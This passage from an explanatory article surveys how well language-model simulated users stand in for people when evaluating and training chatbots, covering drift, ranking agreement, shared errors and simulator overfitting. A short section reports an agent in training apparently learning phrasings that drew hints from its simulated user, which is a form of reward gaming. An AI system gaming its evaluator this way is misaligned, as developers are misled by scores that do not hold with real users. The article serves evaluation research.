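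A third theorem states that if the starting state and the rule are set beforehand, changing the system introduces no bias and the weights all equal 1. Fixing both in advance removes the harm done by the labels. But the proof assumes that the simulated user has learned the human rule correctly, so it can't show that a simulated user will respond properly to a list of recent orders if its training data contained none.

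The remaining repair gives the simulated user the new system's own instructions, so that it can learn how users behave with systems of different kinds. Where those are secret, the tester can write a summary of how the system behaves. These are the results with the very terse assistant:

| User | Words per turn | Conversations with negative sentiment | Conversations where the user refines the request |
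|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% | 41.3% |
| Label from finished conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Same label, plus assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 32.6% |
| State updated each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated state, plus assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% | 40.9% |

With both repairs, the simulated user comes very close to people on a version of the assistant that it never trained with. It is surprising that the instructions help so much, because people never saw them, and in the formula for a whole conversation the user's rule depends only on the text so far. If updating the state had fully solved the problem, adding the instructions would have changed nothing. Probably the model had not learned the human rule well enough from nine assistants, and the instructions made up for some of that. Part of the remaining gap may also arise because the simulated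 users talked with a model trained to imitate the assistants, while people talked with the assistants themselves.

Results on WildChat, where the system did not change, were more mixed. Giving simulated users an updated state instead of a label summarising the whole conversation removed most of the excess length but little of the excess detail. People took 4.3 turns on average, compared with 7.4 for simulated users with the label and 4.8 for those with the updated state. People wrote highly detailed requests in 11.5% of conversations, compared with 24.5% with the label and 21.1% with the updated state.

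### When the model fills in the circumstances

Even without labels, a simulated user can change with the system through user drift, in which the language model fills in what the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia show the same problem with prices. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans and GPT-4o-mini whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at a randomly chosen price between zero and twice the normal price. People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell, even when free products were excluded.

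To find out why, the researchers had the model fill in blanks about the shopping trip. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. These guesses are reasonable, since a high price often means an expensive shop. But they ruin the experiment, because changing the price from $4 to $8 also changes the shop the customer is in.

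They argue that better models won't solve this, because the prompt is ambiguous. "The price is $8" could mean that somebody set the price at $8 or that it happens to be $8. The do-operator separates these two cases, and they have different correct answers, so a model that gives one answer to the prompt must be wrong about one of them.

Adding details to the prompt helps only up to a point. When the researchers fixed the competitor's price in a prompt about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't track prices that closely. It helped more consistently to tell the model about the experiment, including the range from which the price was drawn, and ask it to predict a customer's answer. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the average error in the purchase rate from 53 points to 40. Fine-tuning on people's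 answers about other kinds of product reduced the error much more, to 13 points, or 11 when the prompt also explained the experiment.

In a conversation, the system's behaviour takes the place of the price, and the result is the drift that Lin and colleagues measured. Transcripts from an automated system partly protect against this if they include everything the system could see, because its replies then carry no hidden information about the customer. But most of a language model's training text comes from people, who know things that aren't in the text. For example, a human agent who opens with an apology has often just read the customer's file.

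Explaining the experiment to the model would be harder in a conversation than in a survey. After being told that the experiment compares two chatbots, the model would have to predict at every turn what an uninformed person would write. Gui and Toubia tested only single answers.

### A good recommender and a deliberately bad one

The most direct evidence on new systems comes from Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes and shoes with a chat assistant, in 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, they sent about 80% of the tasks to a good recommender and 20% to a bad one. The bad one had a worse search engine and instructions to misread keywords subtly, return to questions the shopper had already answered and add fun facts. Afterwards, participants reviewed each conversation and marked how they had felt. Frustration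 was more common with the bad recommender (16% against 6%) and satisfaction was less common (23% against 38%).

The researchers compared three simulated users. The first role-played from a prompt that included advice such as quitting when annoyed. The second also received, at every turn, the three human conversations most similar to the current one. The third was a language model fine-tuned on the participants' messages. In the main test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good recommender, and the simulated users then talked with the bad one.

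*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that the role-played user stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as people had. The table gives the distance from people's behaviour with the bad recommender as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

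| Per conversation | Role-played | With examples (good only) | Fine-tuned (good only) | Fine-tuned (good and bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.673 |
| User's words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
| Preferences stated | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.443 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Recommendations rejected | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
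| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.157 |

The simulated user given examples was closer to people than the role-played user on ten of the 11 measures, and the fine-tuned user was closer than the role-played user on nine. The paper's text says that examples generalised better than fine-tuning on eight measures, but its table shows the fine-tuned user closer to people on eight. In the reverse test, the researchers took examples only from the bad recommender and ran the simulated user with the good one. This simulated user was closer to people than the role-played user on nine measures.

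So real conversations help, even when they come from another system. It is less clear whether the experiment measures how much worse a simulated user matches people when the system is new to it. The fine-tuned user that had never met the bad recommender matched people better than the one whose training data included it, on eight measures with two ties. More relevant data should not make a simulated user worse. Differences between training runs may be larger than the effect of an unfamiliar recommender, in which case this comparison is too noisy to estimate Laudy's penalty.

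The very close match on accepted recommendations may not mean that the simulated user adapted, since people's own acceptance rate didn't differ significantly between the two recommenders. Turns are a more informative measure, and on turns even the best simulated user differed from people by 0.436. Two random groups of 300 human conversations with the good recommender differed by only 0.033.

*ConvApparel* also shows roughly how loose the turn-by-turn bound is. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished human from simulated conversations with 99% accuracy, so the total variation between them must be about 0.98 or more. With a total variation that large, the acceptance rate (the share of conversations in which the user accepted something) could differ by 98 points. For the simulated user fine-tuned on conversations with both recommenders, the rate was within 18 points of people's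 with the good recommender and within 8 points with the bad one.

Both recommenders sold the same products through the same chat window, and Meshi and colleagues caution that they tried only one kind of bad behaviour. A company with transcripts from three versions of its chatbot can run the same test by building a simulated user from two of them and checking it against people's conversations with the third. The simulated user's error on the third version is a rough estimate of its error on a fourth, provided that the fourth doesn't differ from the others much more than they differ from one another.

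## Do simulated users put systems in the right order?

A developer choosing between two chatbots needs only the ranking claim to hold, and it can hold even when both scores are badly wrong.

Let $e(a) = V_S(a) - V_H(a)$ be the simulation's error for system $a$. The simulated difference between two systems is the true difference plus the difference between their errors:

$$V_S(a) - V_S(b) = \bigl[V_H(a) - V_H(b)\bigr] + \bigl[e(a) - e(b)\bigr].$$

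If $a$ is better than $b$ with people, the simulation preserves the order exactly when $e(b) - e(a)$ is smaller than the true lead, $V_H(a) - V_H(b)$. Suppose system A succeeds with 70% of people and system B with 66%, and the simulation overrates A by 10 points and B by 15. The simulated scores are then 80% and 81%. B ranks first because its error is five points larger than A's, which is more than A's true lead of four. If both errors were 15 points, they would cancel and A would keep its lead.

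### Why the errors may be unequal

Errors are likely to differ when one system is good at something that simulated users rarely require. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users disclose more than real ones, cause less friction and are more easily satisfied. A system that is good at drawing out vague customers or calming impatient ones gets little credit for it in such a test. In this invented example, B asks better questions than A:

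| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with forthcoming users | 90% | 85% |
| Success with withholding users | 40% | 65% |
| Simulated score (90% forthcoming) | 85% | 83% |
| Score with customers (40% forthcoming) | 60% | 73% |

System A leads by 2 points in simulation but trails by 13 with customers. Each type of simulated user behaves exactly like its human counterpart, so the order reverses only because the mix of user types is different.

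Simulated users can also match real people less closely for some styles of assistant than for others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulated user running on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, overstating pushback by about 7 points after a challenge and 19 points after an endorsement. If pushback lowers the score, this would favour the more argumentative assistant.

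The same simulated user was also much better than people at noticing mistakes. After an endorsement, it disputed 58% of the positions that were wrong and 16% of those that were right, compared with 12% and 7% for people. An assistant that makes many mistakes would therefore get more chances to correct them in simulation than with real people. Another GPT-based simulated user and two Claude-based ones reacted to challenges and endorsements much as people did, so a tester has to check the particular model behind the simulated user.

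Errors may also be unequal when the simulated user comes from the same model family as one of the systems. Seshadri and colleagues suggest this, but their evidence is thin, since GPT-4o succeeded less than a point more often when GPT-4o played the customer than when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, offers a better comparison. Claude normally serves as both its simulated user and its judge. The researchers re-ran three systems with either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles and measured the share of tasks that each system passed on all three attempts. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, GPT-5.4's own score fell by 13.1 points and the other two fell by an average of 25.0, so GPT-5.4 gained about 12 points relative to them. With Gemini in both roles, Gemini's score fell by 7.9 points and the others by 5.2, so Gemini lost about 3 points relative to them.

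Claude Opus 4.6 came first every time, but a relative shift of 12 points would reverse many close comparisons. The user and the judge changed together, so it's unclear which caused the shift. Training one system against the simulated user is another source of unequal errors, since that system may have learned the simulated user's habits.

### Tests of whether the order survives

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two rankings with a correlation. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of systems in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when as many pairs are wrong as right, and −1 for a complete reversal. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. Spearman's ρ also runs from −1 to 1 but is based on how far apart each system's two ranks are, and it is usually somewhat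 higher than τ on the same data.

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on a mathematics problem or a piece of writing, such as an email or a blog post. People rated the assistants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, following profiles of their knowledge or habits, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the simulated conversations.

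*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* covers nine film recommenders. The correct order of the recommenders comes from 467 conversations in which people said whether they were satisfied. A role-played simulated user had 200 conversations with each recommender, and the researchers ranked the recommenders by accepted recommendations relative to conversation length.

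Two other tests concern search and use relevance judgements, which are assessors' decisions about whether a passage or document bears on a question. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) built twelve systems that search for passages during a conversation. A simulated user read each system's top five passages and gave a satisfaction score. The correct order of the systems came from relevance judgements by NIST, the US standards agency. *SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) made ten artificial search systems by mixing true relevance with different amounts of random noise. Four simple programs, none of which is a language model, then simulated users clicking on the results. One of the four imitates how a language model might click.

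| Test | Systems | Source of the correct order | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues, tutoring | 9 | People's ratings | ρ = 0.88 | about 0.5 to 0.98 |
| Dou and colleagues, writing | 9 | People's ratings | ρ = 0.37 | about −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Film recommenders | 9 | People's satisfaction | τ = 0.37 | about −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, 2023 questions | 12 | Relevance judgements | τ = 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
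| Zerhoudi and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 questions | 12 | Relevance judgements | τ = 0.91 in both years | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| Artificial search systems | 10 | Relevance judgements | τ = 0.78 to 1.00 for three of the four simulated users | |

The intervals marked "about" come from a standard approximation and are rough for so few systems.

### Agreement with people's opinions

In their headline result, Dou and colleagues report higher agreement for writing, with a ρ of 0.70 across 27 groups of conversations, one for each of nine assistants with each of three types of document. The corresponding figure for tutoring, with three levels of difficulty, is 0.77. Some of this agreement may arise because certain documents or problems get lower ratings whichever assistant people use, so a developer choosing an assistant needs the figures for the nine assistants themselves.

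For writing, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the nine assistants' simulated and human scores is 0.93, but the rank correlation is only 0.37. People rated seven of the assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, and the other two, both small Phi-3 models, at 7.45 and 5.92. The simulation separated those two from the rest, which is enough to produce a high Pearson correlation, but it put only 23 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the right order.

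The human ranking of those seven assistants isn't reliable either. It rests on 51 conversations per assistant, and when two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time. A second group of people might well rank the assistants differently, so even a perfect simulated user might not reproduce the first group's ranking.

For tutoring, the simulation put 31 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the right order. GPT-4o had extracted the profiles from people's actual conversations, so a profile could reveal that an assistant had left its user confused, which is the same problem as labelling users from finished transcripts. But a simulated user with no profile got 34 pairs right, so leaked information can't explain the good result. This evidence is encouraging, although these nine assistants were easier to separate, with human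 ratings from 5.61 to 8.41.

Dou and colleagues then used their best simulated users to rank 18 assistants. For writing, 17 of them received ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, based on their conversations with the simulated users. Given the earlier result, a lead of a few hundredths of a point is no reason to choose one assistant over another.

In the film test, the simulated user correctly put the two recommenders built on ChatGPT at the top. Among the other seven, it put nine pairs in the right order and eleven in the wrong order, with one tie, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers applied the same measure to people's conversations, τ was 0.78, so much of the disagreement comes from replacing people with the simulated user. The paper concludes that simulation is a viable way to compare versions of one recommender. It reports only one error among the four pairs of versions it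 tested, but its table of scores shows two.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four chat models, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulation recovered the broad order of the models, even though it predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so simulated users may be good enough to rank models even if they don't closely match individual people. However, the test included only four models, and people saw little difference between the top two.

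### Agreement with relevance judgements

The results for search engines are stronger, but they are less informative about people. When Zerhoudi and colleagues removed the simulated user's persona, agreement on the 2023 questions was about as good as with it (τ of 0.79 against 0.72 in repeated scoring). The ranking depended on the language model's ability to recognise a relevant passage. This ability is useful for testing a search engine, but it doesn't show that simulated users react to a conversation as people do.

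Ranking systems by relevance alone would also leave out other things people care about. Some users of one film recommender said that it made relevant suggestions but frustrated them because it was slow, stubborn and prone to misunderstandings.

The test with artificial search systems is easier still. The three simulated users that did well click more often on relevant results, and the relevance labels come from the same judgements that set the correct order, so high agreement is almost guaranteed. The fourth simulated user ignores relevance and prefers results near the top of the page, and its τ was between −0.11 and 0.20. The systems also differ only in how much noise they contain, so none of them has a special strength that the simulated users could miss.

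### What a high correlation says about close rivals

A correlation counts pairs of systems that are easy to order along with pairs that are hard. Suppose twelve systems fall into three groups of four: poor, average and good. Of the 66 pairs, 48 contain systems from different groups and 18 contain systems from the same group. A simulated user that always orders the groups correctly, but guesses the order within each group, has an expected τ of $48/66 \approx 0.73$. That is higher than the 0.66 that Zerhoudi and colleagues found for the 2023 questions. Yet this simulated user would be useless for choosing between two good systems.

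Their results for similar systems varied from year to year. Among the six closest systems, τ was 0.33 in 2023, which could easily be chance, and 0.87 in 2024. When they added two search systems from the organisers of the 2023 competition, the simulated user ranked the second-best system first and the third-best tenth out of 14.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 14 models on τ²-bench, most of them at two randomness settings, for a total of 25 agents. A language-model judge scored the agents' conversations with simulated customers, and the researchers compared its ranking with the one from the benchmark's automatic check of the same conversations. Overall, the two rankings agreed very closely (ρ = 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the judge scored the worse agent higher 31% of the time (95% interval 11.6% to 50.0%), compared with less than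 1% of the time for all other pairs.

Such close pairs made up 30% of all pairs, and 55% of pairs among the better half of the agents, which are the ones a company is most likely to choose between. Some of the 31% reflects chance in the automatic check, which cannot reliably separate agents this close either. But both rankings came from the same simulated conversations, so the 31% leaves out any error that the simulated customers introduced, and a comparison with people could be worse.

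Systems with similar success rates are hard to rank with real people too. If A's true success rate is 70% and B's is 66%, B will score higher about a quarter of the time in a study with 100 conversations per system, and about 8% of the time with 500. Thousands of simulated conversations would remove this sampling error, but not a difference between $e(a)$ and $e(b)$.

Kendall's τ also counts a reversed pair the same whether the systems are one point apart or thirty. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore combines agreement on the order of systems and on the size of the gaps between them. Neither measure guarantees that a simulated user is fair to a particular new system, and ordinary tests of realism can also miss this bias.

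### What agreement among simulated users shows

A tester with no human data might run several simulated users and trust the result if they agree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) examined this idea using survey answers rather than conversations. Six language models from four families answered 60 questions from international opinion surveys as if they were randomly chosen residents of 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared their average answers with the real survey results, for single countries (levels) and for differences between two countries (contrasts).

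For a given question and answer option, the error of model $s$ in country $c$ has three parts:

$$e_{s,c} = \bar a + p_c + m_{s,c}.$$

All six models share the error $\bar a$, which is the same in every country, and the error $p_c$, which varies by country. The remaining error, $m_{s,c}$, is specific to each model and averages to zero over the six. Shared error made up 58% of the variance (95% interval 53% to 65%), and 65% of that shared variance was constant across countries (56% to 72%).

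Subtracting one country's result from another's cancels the constant part of the shared error, just as comparing two systems cancels the error when a simulation overrates both equally. But the difference includes the varying error of both countries. If those errors are unrelated, their variances add, so a comparison is more accurate than a single estimate only if the constant part of the shared error is larger than the varying part. The varying part accounts for 21% of the variance, which doubles to 42% for a difference between two countries, compared with 58% for the constant and varying parts together in a single country. This fits the modest improvement that Zerhoudi found, from an average error of 19.9 percentage points for levels to 16.6 for contrasts.

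Zerhoudi then tested whether disagreement among the models could identify bad estimates, defined as those more than 10 percentage points off. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.87 for contrasts and 0.71 for levels, where guessing would give 0.5. These figures are somewhat inflated, because variation in the models' answers also affects which estimates count as clearly good or bad. When Zerhoudi considered only the sampling error in the human surveys, the AUCs fell to 0.78 and 0.63.

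Disagreement works less well for levels because it doesn't reflect error the models share. Suppose three models estimate that 79%, 80% and 81% of a country's people agree with a statement. The spread is the same whether the true figure is 80% or 60%. Adding the same amount to every model's estimate changes the error but leaves the disagreement unchanged.

Zerhoudi confirmed this by estimating the constant error for each question and option from seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 points to 12.9, while the disagreement among the models didn't change. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the estimates worse.

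Agreement between models was a poor reason to trust a contrast, even though disagreement is most useful for contrasts. Of 14,388 contrasts, 20% were clearly within the 10-point margin, 32% were clearly outside it, and 48% were too uncertain to classify. With every question weighted equally, 63.7% of the classifiable contrasts were outside the margin. Removing the fifth of contrasts with the most disagreement lowered this only to 54.8%. The models still shared errors that differed between countries, and those errors don't cancel when countries are compared or show up as disagreement.

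It's uncertain how far these percentages apply to conversations, where systems would take the place of countries. Zerhoudi notes that an error would cancel in the same way if it were constant across systems, but researchers have to test whether it is. In a small analysis of conversations about donating to charity, the models' errors were smaller for contrasts than for levels. All the models overstated how engaged people would be, so uniformly that Zerhoudi couldn't test whether disagreement predicted errors.

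Simulated users of any kind can agree with each other because they share an error. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer, the judge's ranking of the 25 agents agreed with the automatic check almost as well as before (ρ of 0.93). The result therefore probably didn't depend on a quirk of one model, but both models could still share an error, such as being too patient with a system that asks for the same details twice. If simulated users disagree about which of two systems is better, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester has a good reason to ask real people.

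## What happens when systems are trained or chosen against the same simulated user?

Developers usually change a prompt or train a system a little longer, test it against the same simulated user again, and keep whichever version scores higher. After enough rounds, a rising score may mean only that the system suits this simulated user better. Simulator overfitting is the part of a score gain that comes from fitting one simulated user's habits and disappears with other users.

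A system can become overfitted to a simulated user through training or selection. In training, the system learns from the simulated user's responses and may pick up tricks that work only on that user. In selection, the developer tries many versions without training them on the simulated user and keeps the highest-scoring one, which often just happens to suit that user. Selection is easier to overlook, because a team that has never trained on a benchmark may still have chosen its prompt, model and settings by the benchmark's scores.

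### Choosing the best of 20 versions

Suppose a company writes 20 versions of its chatbot's instructions, and each would succeed with exactly 70% of customers. The simulated user has habits that favour some versions. It may answer short questions fully but ignore the second half of a long message, for instance, so versions that ask short questions do better with it. Suppose such habits make the simulated scores vary between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected lead over the average version is

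$$1.87 \times 3 \approx 5.6 \text{ points}.$$

The company would report a gain of 5.6 points, and its customers would be no better off.

More conversations with the same simulated user don't remove this lead. With 500 conversations per version, sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the winner's expected lead is 6.8. With 50,000 conversations, sampling error almost disappears, but the lead only falls to 5.6 because the simulated user has the same habits in every conversation. If the company re-runs the winner as a check, it will find the same lead and may take this as confirmation.

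In practice, some versions are better than others. If the true success rates also have a standard deviation of 3 points, unrelated to the simulated user's habits, the winner's expected lead is 7.9 points in simulation and about 4 with real people, so choosing by simulated score still helps. The part of the lead that doesn't carry over grows slowly with the number of versions. If all versions are equally good, the top scorer's expected lead in simulation is 7.5 points among 100 versions and 9.7 among 1,000.

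### Simulation optimisation bias

Robotics researchers have a name for this effect. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied robot controllers that learn in physics simulators, whose settings for things like mass and friction never quite match the real robot. Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the score of controller $\theta$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$. A designer draws $n$ simulators at random and picks the controller with the highest average score across them, $\hat J_n(\theta)$. The simulation optimisation bias is

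$$b = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Bigr] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\theta,\xi)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first term is the winner's expected score in the simulators used to choose it. The second is the best average score any controller could achieve over all possible settings. The bias can't be negative, because in any draw of simulators the winner scores at least as high as the controller that is best overall. The bias arises even if the simulators' settings are right on average. In the chatbot example, the versions are the controllers, $n$ is 1 and the bias is 5.6 points.

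Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected bias never grows, and usually shrinks, as $n$ rises, because one controller has to suit more simulators. They used an estimate of this kind of overfitting to decide when to stop training, and their controllers worked on two real balancing machines without further training. But the theory treats the real robot as one more draw from the same distribution of settings as the simulators. This is plausible when a designer is unsure of a robot's exact weight, but much less plausible when the simulators are language models and the real case is a human customer.

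### Dialogue strategies in 2005

Dialogue researchers saw systems overfit to the simulated users they were trained against long before language models could play users. For *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues built three statistical simulated users from 697 recorded conversations with travel-booking systems. The simplest, the bigram model, chose its reply based only on the system's last move. The most elaborate, the Pietquin model, also kept track of the user's goal. They trained a booking strategy with each model over 100,000 rounds, then tested every strategy on all three models. A strategy earned points for each travel detail it obtained and confirmed, and lost a point for every action it took.

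The strategy trained with the bigram model scored 129.9 with that model but 62.9 with the Pietquin model. The best hand-written system in the recordings scored 108.2. The strategy had learned to repeat a detail, such as the destination, back to the user and wait. The bigram model usually replied to this, but the Pietquin model often stayed silent, as a person might after hearing nothing to correct, so the system kept wasting turns. The strategies trained with the two better models did well with all three models.

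Those strategies still had a flaw that tests on the three models could not reveal. Every learned strategy opened by asking for all four travel details at once, while the systems in the recordings asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing details at a time. Real callers would struggle with so many questions, and some would hang up, but the three models did neither. Schatzmann and colleagues found the flaw by examining what the strategies did, and they did not test the strategies with people.

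### One assistant and four simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested their trained assistants with people. They trained four copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user. All four simulated users were built on the same larger model. The rest of the training setup was the same for every copy, including the reward, which was the average score from two language-model judges. Each training run used about 100,000 conversations of up to five turns.

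Three of the simulated users were role-played. The first wrote every message itself, the second began with a real person's opening message, and the third also received a random persona. The fourth was fine-tuned and also began with real opening messages. The researchers fine-tuned a fifth on later conversations with newer assistants and kept it for testing only.

The table shows the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100. Each column is an assistant, and each row is the simulated user that tested it.

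| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with role-played | Role-played, real opening | Role-played, real opening and personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-played, real opening and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
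| Fine-tuned, never used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Raw scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. In the first row, where the plain role-played user does the testing, the assistant trained with that user scores almost the same as the one trained with the fine-tuned user (88.5 against 88.7). When the fine-tuned user does the testing, the same two assistants are nearly 10 points apart. A developer who tested only with the role-played user would therefore conclude that the choice of training user made no difference.

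Training with the role-played user raised the score by 20.0 points with that user but by only 12.0 with the fine-tuned one. By this measure, 8 of the 20 points were simulator overfitting. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user gained more than 21 points with each of the fine-tuned users, so less room to improve doesn't explain the smaller gain.

Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user and the one trained with role-play after a real opening. When the fine-tuned user tested them, both scored lower in longer conversations, but the second assistant's score fell much faster, so the gap widened. When the role-played user tested them, the gap stayed about the same at every length. This would be expected if each turn takes an assistant trained only on cooperative replies further from the situations it saw in training, much as small errors in a simulated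 user add up over a conversation.

### What people preferred

In the test with people, 283 Prolific participants wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better reply, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns. The study compared the untrained assistant, the one trained with the plain role-played user and the one trained with the fine-tuned user. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

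| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned-user-trained against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned-user-trained against role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-played user therefore produced no improvement that people could detect, though the interval does not rule out a small one. Training with the fine-tuned user produced a modest but clear improvement, which tended to grow in later turns.

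Only the fine-tuned user began with real opening messages, so the comparison with role-play doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Results on WildBench, an automated test built from real conversations, help to separate the two effects. Assistants trained with a plain role-played user beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. The win rate was 59.9% when role-play began with real openings, 61.3% when personas were added as well, and 68.4% with the fine-tuned user. Real openings therefore account for perhaps a third of the difference between the first and last figures. A larger role-played user brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned one raised the win rate to 75.0%. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned user because its conversations come from WildChat, the collection that user learned from, a problem the writing study doesn't have.

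The benefit also depends on the task. The choice between the role-played and fine-tuned user made no significant difference on WildBench's mathematics and coding questions. It mattered most for creative writing, role-playing and editing, where the assistant has to work out what the person wants.

### Why a held-out simulated user was too optimistic

A held-out simulated user is one that took no part in training or selection. The fine-tuned user was held out for the assistant trained with plain role-play, and the result with that user still rose from 60.9 to 72.9. People in the writing study, however, did not prefer that assistant to the untrained one. The held-out test correctly showed that training with the fine-tuned user works better, but it also suggested a large benefit from role-play training that people didn't notice.

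The two tests differed in several ways. The simulated conversations covered many kinds of requests, while people did only writing tasks. The simulated test also gave average scores, and a 12-point rise in an average score doesn't correspond to any particular win rate.

The scorer may matter most, and a test that replaces only the simulated user can miss overfitting to it. Suh and colleagues changed the simulated user in their cross-simulator test but kept the judges used in training, so an assistant that had learned to score well with those judges would keep that advantage with every user. Participants often praised the role-play-trained assistant's thorough, tidy drafts but found it stiff and too reliant on bullet points. A language-model judge may well reward the tidiness without penalizing the stiffness. On WildBench, which used three other judges, the same assistant's win rate over the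 untrained one was only 55.4%, closer to people's verdict.

### Agents that learned from other simulated users

In customer-service tasks, a program can score the agent by checking the final database, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) still found signs of overfitting to the simulated user. They trained two copies of an agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and changed only the user's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. One copy trained with a nearly deterministic user (temperature 0.1) and the other with a more varied one (1.0). The researchers then tested both copies on τ²-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

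The agent trained with the predictable user learned faster and earned higher rewards in training. But when GPT-4.1 simulated a retail customer, that agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer, so the agent hadn't simply become worse at the tasks. The agent trained with the more varied user earned lower rewards in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the other agent's.

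A developer who watched only the training user's scores would have kept training well past the peak. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had found phrasings that drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. This is plausible, but the curves alone don't show what the agent learned. They didn't test with people, so we know only that the better agent does better with GPT-4.1.

Training with an agreeable simulated user can also make a system worse at its task. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to help users revise documents and measured how closely the wording of the result matched a target text. The model scored 32.2 before training, 26.1 after training with an ordinary prompted user, and 34.6 after training with a "calibrated" one. They attribute the drop to the prompted user accepting bad edits and revealing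 parts of the answer, which it could see. Practising with such a user does little to teach an assistant to ask good questions.

In mathematics tutoring, however, training with even the prompted user raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, so a flawed simulated user can still be useful for some kinds of training. The calibrated user was trained on conversations in which a larger language model, not a person, played the user, and Wang and colleagues did not test their assistants with people either.

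*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest cross-simulator test. Its simulated user is a nine-billion-parameter model trained on human conversations, people's own reports of what they were thinking, and 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as gradually changing what they ask for. The researchers trained one agent with this user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then scored both in eight environments with nine other user models. The agent trained with the MIMESIS user did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 against the other agent's 26.1.

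That is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on one test user's habits, but the nine results aren't independent. Every user model scored the same trained agents, so one lucky training run could raise all nine scores. All nine users were also language models, which can share errors that people don't make. Phan and colleagues didn't test the trained agents with people, so their study doesn't establish whether the 3.4-point average gain would carry over to real users. There is reason for caution, because Suh and colleagues found a 12-point gain with a held-out simulated user but no detectable gain with people.

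### When a whole field uses one simulated user

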